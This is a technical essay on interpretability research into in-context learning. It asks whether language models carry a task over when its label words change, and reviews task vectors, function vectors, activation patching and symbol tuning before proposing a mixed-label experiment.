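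One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across this task and a task with invented vocabulary, and by as much as 58 points on arithmetic. When the corrupted example changed a correct answer in Qwen3-4B to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's operation 81% of the time. Probes could read both operations from the activations, most clearly in the early to middle layers. Jiao and colleagues then applied the logit lens to prompts that asked for the name of the operation. Both names had almost no probability until the late layers. At the last layer shown, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero without the corrupted example.

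The middle layers thus seem to hold evidence for two rules, and the later layers favour one of them. Removing a few heads improved performance by more than 10%, which suggests that some of them help cause the mistakes. A late change in the output therefore does not establish that the model has finished its inference and is only choosing a word.

Copying activations from a natural prompt into a flipped one could separate these possibilities. Suppose the source prompt has natural labels and asks about an otter, so the model outputs "animal". The receiving prompt has flipped labels and asks about soup, so the model also outputs "animal". We then copy the last token's activation at a middle layer from the source run into the receiving run. If the output changes to "food", the model has combined the otter's class with the flipped labels. The word "food" can't have come from either run's original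 answer, because both were "animal". The test would need a model that reliably follows flipped labels, which excludes Qwen3-4B.

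## Does what a model learns with one set of labels carry over to another?

If a model uses the same inference function for every label space, ten "true"/"false" demonstrations of entailment should still help when the labels change to "cat" and "dog", because the model would only have to learn two new names. A brief search found no direct test of this. The closest experiments study transfer between prompt formats, from long prompts to short ones, or between two sets of sentiment labels, and in most of them it is hard to tell exactly what transferred.

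### The task, the answer and the assignment

| What might carry over | In the entailment example | If the inference is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Judge whether the first sentence entails the second | Can carry over |
| The answer to one query | "Not entailed" for the running children | Can carry over |
| The assignment of words to classes | "Dog" marks pairs that are not entailed | Needs new demonstrations |

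The swaps by Tao and colleagues concern the answer to one query. The receiving run included its own "cat"/"dog" demonstrations, so the model could infer both the task and the label assignment from them. The swaps therefore don't show whether working out a task under one label space helps a model learn it under another.

The invariance equation doesn't guarantee that learning with one set of labels helps with another either, because it compares prompts that each use a single label space. A model could reach the same answer in both prompts and still have to work out the task again whenever the label words changed. To reuse the task, it must also store the task separately from the label words, in a form that still works after demonstrations with other labels.

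### How much do the new names have to specify?

If the label words are known, $k$ words can go with $k$ classes in $k!$ ways, so choosing the right assignment takes

$$\log_2 k! \text{ bits}$$

Two classes leave two assignments, or 1 bit. Four classes, as in AG News, leave 24 assignments, or about 4.6 bits.

A model that already distinguishes the classes could therefore learn their names quickly. With two classes, one demonstration is enough, because if "cat" follows an entailed pair, "dog" must mark the others. With four classes, the first demonstration reduces the 24 possible assignments to 6, a second from another class reduces them to 2, and a third from yet another class leaves only one. If the demonstrations come at random from equally common classes, covering three classes takes an average of 4.3 demonstrations.

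The model also has to learn which words to use as labels. Liu tested models on a task with the labels "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish". With no demonstrations, Pythia-1B preferred the right label to the other three on 80% of the items and Llama-3.2-1B on 95%, but neither model gave the right label an average probability above 0.2%. With eight balanced demonstrations, that probability rose to 33% and 56%, and accuracy was 78% in both models. A general preference for "dog" may have inflated these accuracies, as in Liu's two-class experiments. The demonstrations thus greatly changed which words the models predicted, but didn't make them better at choosing the right label among the four.

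Real models learn arbitrary names much less efficiently than this arithmetic allows. Gemma-2-27B scored 85.1% on ANLI with "true"/"false". If it classified each of 16 "cat"/"dog" demonstrations with the same accuracy, made independent errors, and took a majority vote on what "cat" means, it would get the assignment wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Yet the earlier estimate of its naming errors on ANLI was as high as 30%. The prompt contains more than enough information about the names, so the model must either use it poorly or classify the sentence pairs less accurately under the new labels.

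### Vectors that represent a task

A task vector is an activation from one layer at the end of a prompt with demonstrations, meant to capture what the model learns from them. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, introduced the term. In the method described in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), the experimenter collects a vector at each layer from prompts with 60 examples of one task, such as copying the first of two operands. She then inserts each vector at the same token in prompts that have a query but no examples, and uses the accuracy over 100 queries to choose a layer.

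A function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes from attention heads instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, define it for a prompt $p$ as

$$v(p) = \sum_{a \in A} a(p)$$

where $A$ is a small set of heads and $a(p)$ is the output of head $a$ at the last token. To make the model perform the task in another prompt, the experimenter adds this vector to the residual stream there, multiplied by a chosen strength. Todd and colleagues average the head outputs over many prompts, while Wang, Wang and colleagues compute a vector for each prompt.

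An answer representation, such as "not entailed", is right for only some queries, but a function vector has to work for queries that the experimenter didn't use to make it. If the experimenter makes the vector by averaging over prompts with different queries, no single answer can dominate it.

However, a function vector that works in a prompt without demonstrations must contain more than the task. For the model to output "dog" there, the vector must also supply the word "dog" and the class it stands for, because nothing else in the prompt links "dog" to pairs that are not entailed. With "true" and "false", the model can rely on what the words mean. We should therefore expect function vectors from "true"/"false" and "cat"/"dog" prompts to differ even if the inference is the same. They may share a component for the task, but comparing the whole vectors is the wrong way to test for it.

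Averaging may also remove the assignment. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that a head's output in a prompt with demonstrations always has the form

$$u = w u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes elsewhere, and $b$ is what it copies from the demonstrations. In the toy lookup head described earlier, $b$ is +0.66 for a query about animals, which favours "foo", and −0.66 for one about food, which favours "bar". Its average over both kinds of query is zero. A fixed vector made from such heads would hold no information about which word goes with which class, although the heads themselves choose correctly every time.

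Xiong and colleagues argue more generally that fixed vectors fail when the output depends on the details of the input. Their method stores $w$ and $b$ and applies them to each new query, so the term $w u'$ varies with the query. But it averages $b$ over examples, so it too would lose the toy head's assignment.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that adding a task vector helps more on some kinds of task than others. Without demonstrations, adding the vector raised accuracy from 14.1% to 84.7% on algorithmic tasks and from 6.6% to 63.3% on knowledge tasks, but only from 10.3% to 42.3% on bijections (one-to-one mappings). An assignment of label words to classes is also a bijection, but it has only two or four entries, so we can't tell from these results how well a task vector would work for it.

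### The same concept in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether a model represents a task the same way when the prompt's format changes. They used seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

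They chose the heads for function vectors by their effect on the output. In a prompt with meaningless pairs, such as "House → Cold" and "Eagle → Small", they replaced one head's output with its average from proper antonym prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They then chose a second set of heads using only similarity, taking those whose outputs were most similar for two prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. They call the summed output of this second set a concept vector.

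Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped more by format than by relation, since those from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors, by contrast, grouped mainly by relation. The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the four models.

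To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of translation into French. Given the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added antonym vectors to make the antonym more likely. The next table shows the token whose probability rose most and the increase in percentage points.

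| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | su, the start of a French word (+31) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The function vector evidently contains both "antonym" and the form of the expected answer, which was a French word in one case and a bracketed letter in another. Concept vectors had the same effect whatever their format, but they were usually weaker than function vectors whose format matched the prompt. They also had almost no effect in prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already present but not to start one.

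This is weak evidence against invariance across label words, because changing the format alters much more of the prompt than changing the labels does. Remapping "true" to "cat" leaves the sentences, layout and classes unchanged, and "cat" stands for the same class throughout. In a multiple-choice prompt, the letter "d" can stand for "conceal" in one question and "healthy" in another. So even when the relation is the same, the model can't learn a fixed assignment of letters to answers and has to compare the options in each question instead.

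Opiełka and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the model had to repeat the chosen word instead of its letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the difference between them doesn't come only from the output being a letter. This isn't a test of remapping, because the prompts still listed the options, but it suggests that the layout and the need to choose among options account for much of the difference.

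Nearly orthogonal vectors can also have similar effects. When the researchers moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the most effective head still raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. When they moved outputs from the open-ended prompts into the multiple-choice ones, the largest effect was only 0.02. Later layers may be able to use information in more than one form, as in Qwen3-4B, where the query and the demonstrations represent their class along almost perpendicular directions. It is therefore better to test whether a vector still works after the labels change than to measure its cosine similarity with another vector.

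### From ten examples to one

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* provides better evidence that copying activations between prompts can transfer a rule without the words used to teach it. In the swaps of ABA and ABB rules described earlier, both prompts ended with the same items, so the copied activations might have contained the answer. To address this, a further control copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but shares no items with the receiving prompt.

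In this version, the receiving prompt had one example and the source prompt had ten. The experiment copied only the outputs of the heads that infer the rule at the last token, so the receiving run's own retrieval heads still had to find the item. The next table shows accuracy on the ABA rule.

| Model | One example, no swap | Swap, same items | Swap, different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
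| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama 3.1-8B, the effect was the same whether the source prompt had the same items or different ones, so these heads must carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on particular items. In the other two models, a source prompt with different items had only 69% and 52% of the effect of one with the same items, which suggests that the heads also carry some information about the items. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads in Gemma lowered accuracy to 9%.

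A function vector gave a similar result. Adding it to Gemma's residual stream at 25 times its normal strength raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 1% to 86% in prompts with no examples. When the retrieval heads were removed, accuracy with the vector was only 13%. The vector can specify which item to repeat, but the model still needs those heads to find the item in the query.

This resembles carrying a task over to new label words, but an ABA prompt always has the same abstract answer, "repeat the first item", so moving the rule also moves the answer. Entailment has two possible answers, so the model must still judge the new pair of sentences. A comparable experiment would take activations from a run with ten "true"/"false" demonstrations and put them into a prompt with one "cat" and one "dog" demonstration, which shows the model the label words but gives it little evidence about the task.

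### Experiments that also move the output words

In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) tried to separate the type of task from particular input-output pairs. In one experiment, Kim took prompts that paired names with sports or foods, copied the output of a late feed-forward block at the last token from one prompt to another, and measured the total probability of words in the expected category. Averaged over eight models, copying from a prompt of the same category preserved 114% of the effect of the demonstrations, compared with 0.9% for a prompt of a different category. In a second experiment, Kim copied the whole residual stream from a run where "Tim" goes with "basketball" into one where he goes with "tennis", and the output changed to "basketball" in 62% of cases.

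Kim concludes that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent the task type and the individual pairs. But making food words more probable may only specify which words belong in the answer, which is closer to a label space than to a task. The copied residual stream came from a layer about 92% of the way through the model, where it may already have encoded the word "basketball". The lower percentage is also not evidence that pairs are harder to move, because the first percentage measures a change in probability and the second measures a share of correct words.

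In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) ran the only experiment the search found that moves activations between label sets for the same task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five demonstrations. At layer 8 of 28, they replaced the activations at every demonstration token with averages from ten source prompts. The next table gives the sentiment results, with 20 trials per row.

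| Labels in the source prompts | Labels in the receiving prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | good / bad | 100% |
| good / bad | positive / negative | 95% |
| positive / negative | + / − | 55% |
| + / − | positive / negative | 25% |

They conclude that the model encodes an abstract template for classifying sentiment, separate from particular label words. However, they generally define transfer as output that is correct for the source task. If they used that definition here, a score of 100% means that the model answered "positive" or "negative" after demonstrations labelled "good" and "bad", so the label words were transferred along with the task. It would be evidence of invariance if the model used the source run's information and still answered "good" or "bad".

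A high score is also unsurprising, because the experiment is close to exchanging the demonstrations themselves. After the replacement, all the activations at the demonstrations come from the source prompt. The query's tokens keep any information they received in the earlier layers, but later heads that attend to the demonstrations have access only to the source activations there.

The averaging may explain why activations from "+"/"−" prompts transferred so poorly. Each source prompt had different demonstrations, so the average at one position can mix labels and blur which sentence went with which label. The model can make up for this with "positive" and "negative" because their meanings fit the task, but "+" and "−" may help less. Averaging doesn't explain the 55% in the other direction. If the model always answered "positive" or "negative" at random, it would be right about half the time,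 and 20 trials are too few to distinguish 55% from 50%.

Cheng and Zhang also report that replacing a single activation never transferred a task, at any layer. They replaced activations at the last token of a demonstration, a separator and the first token of the query, whereas Tao and colleagues replaced the last token of the whole prompt, where the model produces its answer. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with both task vectors and the label swaps.

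### Training on arbitrary names

A model can also learn during training to handle new label words. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets. They replaced the usual labels in each prompt with symbols chosen at random from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of characters, and left out the instructions. The models couldn't memorise what a symbol meant, because the same symbol could stand for something else in the next prompt.

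They tested the models on 11 other datasets, using about 270,000 symbols that hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning. In the next table, every prompt has four demonstrations per class and instructions that describe the task. Guessing would give 42.4% accuracy.

| Model | Usual labels, before tuning | Symbols, before | Usual labels, after | Symbols, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
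| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3% | 57.0% | 75.5% | 71.4% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2% | 70.7% | 84.4% | 80.0% |

The instructions identify the task in every column, so the main added difficulty of replacing the usual labels is learning the new names. Replacing the labels lowered Flan-PaLM-62B's score by 17 points before tuning and by only 4 afterwards. The skill of learning label names from demonstrations carried over to new words and new datasets.

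The tuned 62B model still did worse when it had to work out the task from the demonstrations. With symbols as labels, it scored 60.3% without instructions, 11 points lower than with them. With the usual labels, removing the instructions lowered its score by less than 5 points. The words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify a sentiment task, but with arbitrary symbols the model has to infer both the task and the meaning of the symbols from the demonstrations.

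Fine-tuning improved performance on tasks with flipped labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although the fine-tuning data included no flipped labels. On average, the tuned models still did not do significantly better than guessing. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points with the usual labels, perhaps because it now relied less on what the labels mean.

Wei and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know how the tuning changed the computation. It may have strengthened the heads that look up labels without changing how the model infers the task, or it may have taught the model a new way to infer the task. Repeating the "true"/"false" to "cat"/"dog" swaps before and after tuning could help show which happened. If tuning mainly improved label lookup, the flip rate should rise in the layers where swaps already worked, and those layers should stay mostly the same.

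*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applied symbol tuning to speech and compared it with fine-tuning on random labels. Neither was consistently better. In one set of results, the highest score was 25.2 after symbol tuning and 47.0 after random-label tuning. In another, the highest scores were 64.0 and 56.7, respectively. Symbol tuning is therefore not always the best way to prepare a model for new tasks.

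### The missing experiment

An experimenter could test whether a task carries over by putting two label sets in one prompt, with eight "true"/"false" demonstrations followed by four that use "cat" and "dog". A brief search found no study that did this. Liu's prompts with five nonsense labels come closest, but those labels didn't distinguish between classes, so the model had no label-to-class mapping to learn.

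The mixed prompt needs several comparisons.

| Demonstrations before the query | What they provide |
|---|---|
| 4 "cat"/"dog" | The new names and a little evidence about the task |
| 8 "true"/"false", then 4 "cat"/"dog" | The new names and much more evidence about the task |
| 8 with random "true"/"false" labels, then 4 "cat"/"dog" | The new names and the same extra sentences, without their correct labels |
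| 12 "cat"/"dog" | The same amount of evidence under a single label space |

If the task carries over completely, the second prompt should do about as well as the fourth and better than the first and third. A familiar task such as entailment would suit this test poorly, because a model can recognise it even when the labels are random. With a less familiar distinction, such as whether a sentence comes from a government document or a telephone call, the model would have more to learn from the demonstrations.

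If each new label appeared only once, a failure would be hard to interpret, because a model such as Qwen3-4B copies labels reliably only when they repeat. The experiment should therefore use each new label at least twice. It should also compare only the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", since the eight earlier demonstrations may make "true" and "false" likely regardless of what the model has inferred.

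The mixed prompt also tests more than the original label-space invariance. In an ordinary remapped prompt, the model only has to treat all the "cat" demonstrations alike, but in a mixed prompt it must recognise that "true" and "cat" mark the same class. A model that passes the test with single label sets could fail this one by treating the two halves of the prompt as separate tasks.

Demonstrations with different label words may add to the same representation of the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the function vector of a prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual demonstrations, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma 2-2B. To get each demonstration's vector, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. If the same holds when a prompt mixes two label sets, the "true"/"false" and "cat"/"dog" demonstrations would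 each contribute a vector, and any task component they share would grow with every demonstration. An experimenter could test this by estimating the shared component from the "true"/"false" demonstrations, adding it to a prompt with only four "cat"/"dog" demonstrations, and checking whether accuracy rises while the answers remain "cat" and "dog".
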